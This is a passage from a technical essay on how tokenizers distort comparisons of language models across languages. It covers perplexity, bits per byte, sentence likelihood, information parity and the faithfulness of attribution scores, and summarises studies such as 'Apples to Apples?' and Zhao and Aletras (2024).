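*Apples to Apples?* (2026) checks how far this happens in real models. It compares 50 small models based on the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Each was trained on one language's side of a parallel corpus of roughly 20 million words, mostly film and television subtitles. The models cover ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish), each with five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. Because the training content was the same in every language and no model shared its capacity among languages, neither factor can explain a difference in scores.

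The researchers then ranked all 50 models on a shared set of translated sentences. Bits per byte and bits per character consistently placed the Chinese models last. On the three scores that average over tokens, the language hardly mattered, and models with small vocabularies scored better than models with large ones. The researchers computed the rank correlation between each score and the length they suspected of driving that score. A value of 1 or −1 would mean that the length alone predicts the order exactly.

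| Score | Suspected confound | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Token NLL | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Sentence NLL | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence NLL | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence NLL | tokens | −0.19 |

The first five correlations are statistically significant, and in all five, longer sequences score better. Mean reciprocal rank has the opposite sign only because higher values are better for that metric. The pattern also held on two other test sets and in six larger models trained on about 400 million words each of English, Chinese and Arabic.

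Some of this is arithmetic, since any score divided by bytes tends to fall as the number of bytes increases, unless total bits increase in proportion. In these models they did not, so the real languages resembled the invented ones above, with fairly similar total bits and very different lengths.

The last three rows are weaker evidence. None of their correlations is significant, and the researchers conclude that the undivided total is much less sensitive to encoding and segmentation. But the comparisons with characters and bytes use one average per language, which gives only ten data points. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link between total bits and text length could easily go undetected.

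Poelman and de Lhoneux found a similar conflict with French. They trained a separate small model on United Nations documents in each of six languages. French had a lower token NLL than English, which would make it easier to predict, but it stood out as the hardest language in bits per English character. They attribute this to the French translations, which are unusually long, so their total NLL was high even though their NLL per token was low.

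### Russian in first place without training

Multilingual models allow a sharper test, because a model should score badly in a language that is rare in its training data. In its third experiment, *Apples to Apples?* evaluates nine such models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The clearest case is BLOOM, an open model whose developers published its training mix, which the paper lists as 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and no Russian.

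In both sizes of BLOOM tested, Russian had the best perplexity of the four languages. Chinese, with the second-largest share of the training text, had the worst bits per byte and bits per character. Sentence NLL was the only score that ranked the four languages in order of their training shares.

The original GPT-2, trained on English, shows how the Russian result comes about. The sentence NLL here is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

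| GPT-2 | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.8 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Sentence NLL | 99 | 278 | 249 | 251 |
| Accuracy on grammar tests | 97% | 54% | 43% | 50% |

In the grammar tests, a model picks the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-2 clearly has not learned Russian grammar, yet its perplexity is five times lower in Russian than in English. Dividing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a sentence by the average NLL per token gives about 25 tokens for an English sentence and 110 for a Russian one. The Russian sentence has two and a half times the total NLL but more than four times as many tokens, so its NLL per token, and therefore its perplexity, is lower. Some safety systems use perplexity thresholds to flag suspicious prompts, and these thresholds have the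 same problem.

These failures are more convincing than sentence NLL's success, because Russian could not plausibly be BLOOM's best language. The success is weaker evidence because the "correct" order assumes that more training text always means better predictions, and with four languages a score has a 1 in 24 chance of matching that order by luck. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose full training mix is not public, the researchers could check only whether the main training language came first. That language was usually English, so a score that simply favored English would have passed too.

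### How the byte became the standard unit

Bits per byte became popular for comparing models rather than languages. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) traces the search for a fair unit to Claude Shannon, who measured the predictability of English in bits per letter in 1951. In 2012, engineers working on Japanese and Korean voice search noted that per-word perplexities are not comparable between systems with vocabularies of different sizes. Researchers building character-level models later reported bits per character on a standard Wikipedia extract, although several of those results were actually in bits per byte.

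Sabrina Mielke stated the general rule in a 2019 blog post. Perplexities per token are not comparable across segmentations, but any score whose divisor does not depend on the segmentation is comparable. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, Mielke recalls starting the post after reading a paper that claimed it could not compare its results with earlier work because the segmentation differed. OpenAI used bits per byte for one of GPT-2's benchmarks in 2019, and in 2020 the creators of the Pile, a large collection of training text, made it their preferred score. Developers of models that read raw bytes also adopted it, since their models share no vocabulary with ordinary ones.

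In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, the study that linked rich word forms to worse predictions, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) objected to using such units across languages. Their example was the Czech word "puč" and its German equivalent "Putsch". If a model finds both equally predictable, German gets half as many bits per character because it spells the word with six letters instead of three. On translated speeches from the European Parliament, their neural model scored 0.78 bits per character in French and 0.85 in English, so French looked easier. When they divided each language's total bits by the number of characters in the English text, French rose to 0.92, while English stayed at 0.85, the joint-lowest score of the 21 languages.

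### Bits per byte within one language

Bits per byte is still valid for comparing two models on the same text. The number of bytes is the same for both, so the model with the lower score always gave the text a higher probability. This isn't true of perplexity, which a developer can lower just by switching to a smaller vocabulary. Marin, a project that trains open language models, uses bits per byte for this kind of comparison. It runs each model, with its own tokenizer, on the same documents, and its software maps the losses onto the documents' bytes before comparing them. Poelman and de Lhoneux, who doubt nearly every comparison between languages, accept that comparisons between models can be fair in a shared unit such as characters.

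A model could produce the same string through many different segmentations, and the string's true probability is the sum over all of them, but in practice researchers score only the canonical one. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for computing the sum and warn that leaving out the other segmentations may make models look worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The canonical segmentation usually accounts for almost all of the probability, though less reliably for long, complex words.

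Schaeffer and Koyejo raise a more basic objection, that bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers even in English. They consider a model that has learned nothing and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token costs log₂ V bits, so:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

If a model assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, its bits per byte equal the number of tokens per byte times the number of bits per token. A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and increases the second, but the two changes do not cancel out. On English web text, the score is lowest, at 3.24, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and it is 3.93 with about a million. This difference comes from the tokenizers, since both models guess uniformly. A tokenizer gives common strings their own tokens, so even uniform guessing favors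 common text.

No alternative score avoids this without giving up something else. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can meet three reasonable requirements at once: (1) with a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best score; (2) identical predictions get identical scores, whatever the tokenizer; and (3) all untrained models tie. Suppose two untrained models make different predictions because their tokenizers differ, and real text happens to follow the first model's predictions exactly. By the first requirement, the first model must beat a model that has the same tokenizer but copies the second model's predictions. By the second requirement, that copy must score the same as the second model. The first untrained model therefore beats the second, which violates the third requirement.

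Bits per byte meets the first two requirements but not the third. It seems the right choice for comparing finished systems, because users get the tokenizer and the model together, and an advantage from the tokenizer still makes the text more predictable.

Treating a lower score as proof of a more capable model is riskier. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied a public set of models that have the same layers and training documents but use about 85 different tokenizers. They measured bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks and compared it with the models' benchmark results. The correlations ranged from +0.02 for English grammar to −0.30 for school mathematics. They would be strongly negative if better prediction meant better performance. The benchmark results are noisy, but that noise would still have allowed correlations more than twice as strong.

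Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenization researcher, replied that bits per byte should be measured on held-out training text, where it gives a good early signal of performance. Results from the same models partly support this, since bits per byte on such text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the mathematics results. But on multilingual text, models with worse bits per byte tended to do better in grammar and in one of the two programming tests. A difference in bits per byte between two models of Hindi is therefore good evidence of which one predicts Hindi better, but much weaker evidence of which one answers questions in Hindi better.

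### The case for bytes across languages

In their survey, Shani and colleagues recommend scores per byte, character or morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) for multilingual evaluation. They do so because perplexity depends on both how predictable a text is and how the tokenizer splits it. Counting by bytes solves this problem because the tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes in a text. However, they acknowledge that differences between scripts still distort scores per byte.

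Among the 50 models in *Apples to Apples?*, byte counts predicted the ranking by bits per byte as closely as token counts predicted the ranking by perplexity. Switching from tokens to bytes replaced one confound with another about as strong.

Bits per byte differs between languages even for untrained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo repeated their calculation for several languages, with a separate tokenizer for each. The lowest bits per byte that an untrained model could reach was 3.32 in French, 3.24 in English, 3.21 in Chinese, 2.58 in Hindi and 1.83 in Russian. The texts were ordinary web pages and not translations of one another, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the Russian figure is little more than half the English one before any training, so bits per byte is a poor guide to which language a trained model handles better.

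The best vocabulary for Hindi had only 504 tokens, compared with about 24,000 for English and 117,000 for Russian. By the formula above, enlarging it to 262,000 reduced the number of tokens needed to encode the Hindi text by just 13%. The likely cause is that Schaeffer and Koyejo used GPT-2's splitting rule for every language, and this rule splits Hindi words at vowel signs.

The byte confound has the advantage over the token confound of being the same for every model. On a parallel test set, multiplying a language's bits per byte by its byte premium gives the total bits per *English* byte, which is as comparable across languages as the totals are. In the 60-bit example, this gives 0.60 for both Hindi (0.23 × 2.6) and Chinese (0.67 × 0.9). A similar correction to perplexity requires a new token count for every tokenizer. The byte premium must be calculated on the test set itself because it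 varies with the text.

The difference in script inflates or deflates the ratio of a model's Hindi score to its English score in bits per byte, so the ratio is not a fair measure of the model's gap between the two languages. But the script changes the ratio by the same factor for any two models, so comparing their ratios can show which has the smaller gap.

Changes in bits per byte need similar care. Meister and colleagues found that leaving Chinese out of a tokenizer's training text raised bits per byte on Chinese by 0.264, the largest rise of any language. This is good evidence of harm to Chinese, because it compares models on the same Chinese text. It is weaker evidence that Chinese was harmed most, because the same number of extra bits produces a larger rise in a language that uses fewer bytes for the same content. On the 90-byte Chinese sentence in the example, a rise of 0.264 amounts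 to about 24 extra bits, which would raise the score of the 260-byte Hindi sentence by only 0.09.

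## Does equal meaning make likelihoods comparable?

In the previous section's example, a model needed 60 bits for an English sentence and 60 for its Hindi translation. Calling that a tie assumes that the two sentences ought to cost the same. Researchers who compare languages by sentence NLL, the negative log-likelihood summed over a whole sentence or passage, defend the assumption roughly as follows:

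- The sentences translate each other, so they carry the same meaning.
- The sum has no token, character or byte count in its denominator, so the choice of unit cannot favor a language.
- If the totals still differ, the model must be better at one language than at the other.

Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, writing that different totals reflect the quality of the models "unless the translators added or removed information". Much of the dispute over sentence NLL is about how often translators do this.

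### Bits per English character and information parity

Two other scores rescale the same total. One is bits per English character, from the previous section, which divides the total by the length of the English version. The choice of English is arbitrary, as Cotterell and colleagues point out, since another reference language would multiply every score by the same constant.

The other is information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024:

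information parity = total bits for the English version ÷ total bits for the text

Higher parity is better, and a value of 1 means that the text costs the model no more than its English version does. The GPT-2 totals from *Apples to Apples?* in the previous section convert like this:

| GPT-2 | English | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence NLL (nats) | 99 | 249 | 251 | 278 |
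| Information parity | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

For a single model, all three scores put the languages in the same order. Between models, information parity can mislead because it is relative to each model's own English score. Suppose one model needs 100 bits for an English passage and 200 for the Hindi version, while another needs 130 and 200. The second model is worse at English and no better at Hindi, yet its parity for Hindi is 0.65, compared with the first model's 0.50. Using the English total from one fixed model avoids this problem, as does using bits per English character, since the number of characters is the same for every model.

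Passage length can matter too. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) compares pairs of models with matched training data. In one pair of multilingual models, the second model's information parity for Icelandic was 0.013 lower than the first's when scored by sentence, but 0.052 higher when scored by paragraph. Both differences were statistically significant. A paragraph gives a model more context to predict from, and models evidently differ in how much this improves their predictions.

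### The same meaning in other words

Poelman and de Lhoneux reject the inference that texts with equal meaning should have equal negative log-likelihood (NLL). In information theory, the information in a message depends only on how improbable the message is, and Claude Shannon explicitly left meaning out of the definition. Language models are trained on the same quantity, so their NLL measures the information in a particular wording, and two wordings with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

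They illustrate this with invented perplexities. Model A scores 20 on the Spanish question "Sabe jugar al ajedrez". Model B scores 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English questions are acceptable translations, so the translator's choice determines which model scores better.

To see how often this happens, Poelman and de Lhoneux trained small models on about 212,000 parallel passages from the European Parliament. They trained one model with 143 million parameters for each of 21 languages, and a multilingual model with 279 million. Their test set had 1,997 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two independent translations, and a rewording of each that changed as much of the phrasing as possible. They called a sentence inconsistent if the English score fell between the German ones, because which language ranks higher then depends on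 which German version the test uses.

With separate English and German models, 47% of sentences were inconsistent on NLL per token. With the multilingual model, 51% were, so sharing one model didn't help. Bits per character and mean reciprocal rank gave 50% to 52%. If the five scores for each sentence were in random order, the English score would fall between German scores 60% of the time. A single sentence is therefore nearly useless for ranking the two languages.

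Averages over the whole test set behaved better at first. English scored worse than all four German sets on every metric. But the researchers then re-sorted the German versions, putting the lowest-scoring version of every sentence into one set, the next lowest into another, and so on. The averages for the separate models were:

| Score | German, four original sets | English | German, re-sorted sets |
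|---|---|---|---|
| NLL per token | 6.43–6.64 | 6.91 | 5.89–7.23 |
| Bits per character | 2.09–2.20 | 2.27 | 1.82–2.44 |

A study that used the easiest re-sorted set would find German easier than English, and one that used the hardest would find the opposite. This is a worst case, because translators don't choose their wording by the model's scores. But it shows that wording alone can shift an average by several times the gap between the languages.

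Neither score in the table is a total. Poelman and de Lhoneux did not run this test on sentence NLL, bits per English character or information parity, so they have not directly shown that those scores reverse. A rough calculation suggests that they would. In Cotterell and colleagues' parliamentary speeches, German used about 16% more characters than English. If the same ratio held here, the four original German sets would score 2.4 to 2.5 bits per English character, compared with 2.27 for English, making German harder than English instead of easier. The re-sorted sets would range from 2.1 to 2.8, with English still in between.

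### Two independent translations

The second experiment in *Apples to Apples?* answers this objection. It uses the same news sentences but drops the rewordings, keeping only the two independent German translations. The researchers also built a "lowest" set from the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and a "highest" set from the higher-scoring one. They scored everything with their English and German models, each in five vocabulary sizes.

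English scored better than all four German sets on sentence NLL. Which language scored better on perplexity, NLL per token and mean reciprocal rank could depend on the translation, especially for models with larger vocabularies. Bits per byte and bits per character were as stable as sentence NLL but gave a different ranking, so stability alone doesn't show that a ranking is right.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on random samples of different sizes, with 15 draws for each size. Rankings were unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. They conclude that mismatches between individual sentences are noise, which averages out.

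This test was easier than the original because it dropped the rewordings and took the lower of two scores instead of the lowest of four. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average almost twice as far below the mean as the lowest of two. The paper acknowledges that the lowest German set might rank below English if the rewordings were included.

It defends the exclusion by arguing that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. "Can you play chess?" might be about whether someone has a board or is allowed to play, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about knowledge. If they carry different information, there is no reason to expect a model to give them equal probability.

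That is a fair point about paraphrases, but it also applies to translations, because a translator of the Spanish question has to choose between these same two English sentences. The paper accepts that translations of one source can also differ in information, and argues only that they vary less because they have to stay close to the original. It therefore accepts Poelman and de Lhoneux's objection in principle but disputes the size of the effect. The remaining question is whether differences in wording cancel out over a test set or consistently raise or lower one language's total.

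### How much depends on the translator

Adding sentences helps only with differences that average out across sentences. The figure of 500 comes from English and German, which are closely related and share a script. The number of sentences needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two languages' scores, so a gap half as large would take about 2,000. FLORES, the standard set for such comparisons, has 2,009 sentences in more than 200 languages, which may be too few to rank two languages with an even smaller gap.

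If a translator is wordy throughout, a larger sample of the same translation does not help. Mielke and colleagues measured this effect with 106 Bibles in 62 languages. They modeled the total bits for each verse as:

total bits = size of the verse's content × e<sup>d</sup> × random variation

Here *d* is the difficulty of the language, or of one particular Bible. A rise of 0.05 in *d* means about 5% more bits for the same content. For models that used byte-pair encoding, *d* had a standard deviation of 0.076 across all the Bibles. The standard deviation was about 0.05 among the 11 German Bibles, about the same among the 11 French ones, and about 0.02 among the four English ones. Differences in style within a language therefore accounted for a bit less than half of the overall variance.

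Bibles differ in style more than most texts. On a machine translation test set with four English versions of each sentence, the standard deviation was only 0.01. For a test set with one translation per language, gaps of a few percent could plausibly come from the translators. GPT-2's Russian total is two and a half times its English one, which is too large a gap for translators to explain. Cotterell and colleagues' French score, 8% above the English one, is a less clear case, although the speeches had many translators, whose habits should partly cancel out.

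The direction of translation could also matter, because many linguists think translated text is simpler than original writing. Mielke and colleagues at first seemed to confirm this, finding that original speeches in eight languages took about 2.7% more bits to encode than translated ones. But their models had trained mostly on translated text. When they trained on equal amounts of both, the difference nearly disappeared (−0.4%, ±2.2 points). So translated text had taken fewer bits because the models had trained on more of it, not because it was easier in itself. The same effect could make translations harder to predict for a model trained mainly on original writing.

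### What a perfect model would need

Even perfect translations might not deserve equal totals. On average over many texts, a model's total has two parts:

total bits = bits a perfect model would need + excess bits from the model's errors

Only the excess over what a perfect model would need reflects how well a model knows the language. If a perfect model would need 50 bits for the English sentence in the earlier example and 40 for the Hindi one, the model's equal scores of 60 bits include an excess of 10 bits in English and 20 in Hindi. Nobody knows the perfect model's figures for any real language.

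Grammar gives some reason to expect the likelihoods of translations to differ. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) reprints a FLORES sentence about "scientists from the Stanford University School of Medicine". English has to mark the plural, while the Chinese word for "scientist" can stay the same for one or several. A Spanish translator also has to choose between "científicos" and "científicas". Some other languages require speakers to indicate how they know something, which is optional in English. But obligatory marking adds bits only to the extent that it is unpredictable, so "científicos", the default for a mixed group, adds very few.

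Cotterell and colleagues left this question open when they found that models needed more bits to predict text in languages with many word forms. The extra endings might carry information that no model could predict, or they might be predictable from the rest of the sentence but the models failed to learn the pattern. In their data, Finnish needed 1.05 bits per English character and English 0.85. After they reduced all words to dictionary forms, Finnish fell to 0.79, below English at 0.83. This shows that the endings caused the gap, but not which explanation is right, because removing an ending removes both its information and the difficulty of predicting it.

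A later result supports the second explanation, at least for Finnish. Mielke and colleagues repeated the analysis on parliamentary speeches in the same 21 languages with newer, probably better-tuned models. Finnish became much easier relative to the other languages, although the information in the language had not changed. The correlation between the number of word forms and difficulty fell from 0.59 to about 0.1 and was no longer significant. The original finding may still hold in some form, because the number of distinct words in a language's training text strongly predicted difficulty on the Bibles. That number is higher in languages with many word forms.

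The same study shows that sentence NLL still depends on segmentation. When the researchers switched from character-level models to byte-pair models, German remained the hardest language, but almost all the others changed rank. Not dividing by the token count removes a measurement artifact but keeps the effect of segmentation on what a model learns. That effect should remain if the aim is to measure how well the finished model predicts each language.

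*Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that sentence NLL assumes roughly equal information across languages, and that linguists have found evidence on both sides. It argues that any difference in information would come from the languages, not from an engineering choice such as vocabulary size, so sentence NLL is the least biased of the common scores. This is a good reason to prefer it to perplexity, but a gap that comes from the language is still not a fault in the model being audited. Poelman and de Lhoneux point to a database of close translations with detailed grammatical annotation, proposed in 2014, that might have allowed such differences to be measured. It was apparently never completed.

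Sentence NLL rankings also varied more across test sets than rankings by the other scores. The paper treats this as a strength, arguing that sentence NLL responds to the actual content while the other scores mostly reflect text length. But if Poelman and de Lhoneux's objection is right, we would expect the same instability, since different test sets have different translators.

Comparing two models on the same texts avoids the equal-information assumption. Suppose an older model needs 100 bits for an English passage and 150 for its Hindi translation, while a newer one needs 95 and 120. The newer model has removed 5 bits of excess in English and 30 in Hindi, however many bits a perfect model would need, because that unknown number cancels when one model's total is subtracted from the other's. It doesn't cancel in a ratio such as information parity.

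### Probability spread over several segmentations

Comparing languages by sentence NLL also requires that the score of the canonical segmentation be the score of the string. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. A model with this vocabulary can produce the string "cab" as cab, ca+b, c+ab or c+a+b. Researchers normally score only one segmentation instead of summing the probabilities of all of them, so the usual sentence NLL is always slightly too high. This would penalize a language whose other segmentations carry more of the probability.

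The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. They draw segmentations at random, divide the probability of each by the chance of drawing it, and average the results. Chirkova and colleagues did this for a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters on FLORES sentences in seven languages. Counting the other segmentations reduced the total by these amounts:

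| Language | Reduction in total bits |
|---|---|
| French | 0.10% |
| Vietnamese | 0.10% |
| Spanish | 0.14% |
| Indonesian | 0.34% |
| Chinese | 0.46% |
| Urdu | 1.00% |
| Basque | 1.31% |

The bias slightly disadvantages Basque and Urdu, which had the least training text of the seven languages. The usual method makes Basque look about 1.2% worse relative to French than it should. The researchers suspect that long, complex words are partly responsible. In English Wikipedia text, GPT-2 almost always assigned the highest probability to the canonical segmentation of common words, but often did not for words such as "semiaquatic".

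Cao and Rimell report that perplexity fell by up to 1.9% in English and 0.9% in German. These effects look larger because perplexity is an exponential of the average loss. In bits, the same reductions are only about 0.4% and 0.2%. The largest effects were on texts unlike the training data, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

These studies used small models and did not include the most fragmented languages. A language with many possible segmentations need not lose much probability to them, because nearly all of them could have negligible probability. If a tokenizer already splits text almost as finely as it can, there are few alternative segmentations to take up probability. Alternative segmentations can still carry useful information. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites work by Geh and colleagues in which using the probabilities of these segmentations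 improved answers to questions.

If researchers count only canonical segmentations, the probabilities of all possible strings can add up to less than 1. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proposes, as one remedy, ruling out all other segmentations rather than adding them in, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. For complete texts, this rescaling lowers every total from a given model by the same number of bits, so the differences between languages stay the same. Adding up the segmentations can change those differences, but for the languages in the table the change matters only when two totals are within about 1% of each other. The choice of translator could also determine which of two languages that close comes first.

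## Attribution scores when a word is one token or six

Attribution scores estimate how much each input token contributed to a model's output. Safety researchers use them to check, for example, whether the dangerous word in a request influenced the reply. But a word can seem less important just because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

### Scoring tokens and testing the scores

Three simple methods are:

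- Attention: At each position in a text, a language model mixes in information from other positions. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set the proportions of the mix. A token's score is the weight it receives, either in one layer or averaged over many.
- Gradient: The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed slightly.
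- Gradient times input: This method multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. The result estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

Integrated gradients refines the third method by using the average gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could be added.

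These methods often disagree, so researchers test their faithfulness, the degree to which the scores pick out the inputs that the model really used. The two usual tests keep or delete the top-scoring tokens and track the probability *p* that the model gives to its original answer:

sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(top tokens alone)]

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens)

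If *p* is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 for the top tokens alone and 0.3 without them, sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. Higher is better for both. (Some papers define sufficiency as the drop itself, so that lower is better.)

### A decisive word in six pieces

Suppose one word decides the model's answer and scores 0.6 as a single token, while a minor word scores 0.2. In another language, the decisive word is split into six tokens that score 0.1 each, and the minor word is still one token. Researchers can rank the individual tokens, or first combine the six scores into a word score.

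| Ranking by | Decisive word, one token | Decisive word, six tokens | Minor word | Top-ranked word after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.6 | 0.1 each | 0.2 | minor |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | decisive |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | minor |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | minor |

Only the sum gives the same ranking in both languages. With any of the other rules, a researcher would conclude that the model relies on different words in the two languages.

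The sum works here because a fixed total is divided among the six pieces. But if an irrelevant word has six pieces that score 0.04 each, its sum of 0.24 wrongly ranks it above the minor word. The mean would rank that irrelevant word correctly, but not the decisive one.

### When adding up the pieces is justified

Researchers use all of these rules. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's pieces, *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit, leaves the step to the user. The choice doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole examples within a prompt and found the same overall trend whether it used the sum or the maximum.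 But the choice is more likely to affect comparisons between languages, because one language has more pieces per word throughout.

Summing a word's token scores is justified when the scores are shares of a meaningful total. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the blank input. The scores from *DePass* (2025) add up exactly to the model's raw score for the output token. Summing is also justified, as an approximation, for gradient times input, because its estimates of the effect of removing each token add up to its estimate for removing them all.

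For other methods, adding up the pieces is only a convention:

- Attention weights do add up to 1, but they are not measured in units of contribution, and a word can collect more attention simply by occupying more positions.
- With plain gradients, researchers often use the length of the gradient vector as the score, and lengths don't add. The combined length for the six pieces in the example would be √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24, instead of 0.6.
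- Methods that delete one token at a time can err in either direction. If losing any piece makes the decisive word unrecognizable, each piece scores 0.6 and the sum is 3.6. If the model can guess the word from the other five pieces, each piece scores 0.

Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they can still give more credit to words that are split into more tokens. Suppose an answer depends on two words together, one with six tokens and one with a single token, and removing any of the seven tokens eliminates the effect. Each token then gets 1/7 of the credit, so the six-token word gets 6/7 and the single-token word gets 1/7. If the method treated each word as one unit, they would get 1/2 each. *TokenShapley* (2025) sums values over both the tokens of a context sentence and the tokens of the response. It cites the linearity of Shapley values, which justifies summing over response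 tokens but not over context tokens.

One way to avoid the problem is to remove or alter all of a word's tokens together. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that, for speech models on word-based tasks, altering whole words gave much more reliable scores than combining fine-grained scores afterwards.

Whole words are not always the best unit, however, because a word's total score hides the scores of its parts. Turkish, for example, expresses negation with a suffix, and *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows examples in which such suffixes receive high scores.

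### What a 20% budget keeps

Faithfulness tests usually keep or delete a fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 20%. Suppose the English sentence in the example has ten words of one token each. A test that keeps the top 20% keeps two tokens, which is enough for the decisive word and the minor one. The sentence in the other language also has ten words, but its decisive word is split into six tokens, so the sentence has 15 tokens and the test keeps three. Ranking by token, the test keeps the minor word and two of the six pieces. No ranking could fit all six pieces into three tokens. The explanation may therefore fail the sufficiency test in this language even though its scores were correct.

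Many studies also compare an explanation with random sets of the same number of tokens, since deleting almost anything changes a model's output. Fragmentation affects these baselines too. One random pair in five includes the decisive word in the English sentence, while a random set of three tokens in the other language can never contain the whole word.

The problem grows when every word is split into several tokens. With ten words of four tokens each, the budget is eight of the 40 tokens, and fewer than 1 in 100 random sets would contain even one complete word. A method that gives neighboring tokens similar scores would keep more words whole, so it could beat the random baseline without finding the right words. This would make explanations look more faithful in the language whose words are split into more tokens. Drawing whole words at random would be a fairer baseline.

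### Less faithful scores in a multilingual model

The main evidence that finer segmentation lowers faithfulness comes from *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024). The paper studied text classifiers from an older generation of models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. For each language, it compared two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with their monolingual counterparts, BERT and RoBERTa. It tested five attribution methods on three tasks per language and divided every faithfulness score by that of a random ranking.

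Explanations of XLM-R were less faithful than those of RoBERTa, by 0.100 on sufficiency and 0.226 on comprehensiveness, but explanations of mBERT were slightly more faithful than those of BERT. Zhao and Aletras suggest that tokenization is the reason, because XLM-R splits words much more finely than RoBERTa, while mBERT and BERT differ less. The table gives the multilingual model's figure minus the monolingual model's, and leaves out Chinese because it has no agreed fertility.

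| Model pair | Language | Fertility | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT − BERT | English | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| mBERT − BERT | Spanish | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| mBERT − BERT | French | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| mBERT − BERT | Hindi | +0.36 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| XLM-R − RoBERTa | English | +0.20 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| XLM-R − RoBERTa | Spanish | +0.12 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
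| XLM-R − RoBERTa | French | +0.19 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| XLM-R − RoBERTa | Hindi | −2.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

They report correlations between the fertility gap and the faithfulness gap of −0.86 for sufficiency and −0.91 for comprehensiveness. (Their calculation used faithfulness gaps from a larger version of XLM-R. With the figures above, the correlations would be −0.83 and −0.94.)

These correlations rest on only six points, from English, Spanish and French. All three mBERT points show a gain in faithfulness and all three XLM-R points show a loss, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between two model families, which also differ in size and training data. Size seems to matter by itself, since the larger XLM-R has nearly twice the sufficiency gap of the smaller one (−0.186 compared with −0.100, averaged over all five languages), although both tokenize text the same way.

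Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out because its faithfulness gaps were small, but those small gaps make it a counterexample to the idea that finer segmentation lowers faithfulness. The Hindi RoBERTa uses 3.67 tokens per word and XLM-R only 1.52, yet the two models are almost equally faithful. Including Hindi would weaken the correlations to about −0.1 and −0.2.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in French, where they replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with the one from the French RoBERTa. Averaged over the five attribution methods, faithfulness moved most of the way to the French model's level:

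| | XLM-R | XLM-R with French tokenizer | French RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.51 |

The new tokenizer closed about 70% of the gap on both tests, while the rest of the network started from the same weights. This suggests that the tokenizer probably affects measured faithfulness in French. But the tests delete tokens, and the new tokenizer changed what counts as a token, so the smaller gap could mean either that the model became easier to explain or that the tests became easier to pass.

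Two other results suggest that the gap between models comes at least partly from the test. First, the gap depends on the budget. For Spanish, mBERT's advantage over BERT in sufficiency was 0.236 when the test kept the top 10% of tokens and 0.027 when it kept 50%. Second, Zhao and Aletras also ran "soft" versions of both tests, which have no budget and instead perturb each token in proportion to its score, and found no consistent difference between multilingual and monolingual models. The soft tests may be less sensitive, though, since their average scores all lie between 0.98 and 1.22.

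### Faithful in Hindi, unfaithful in French

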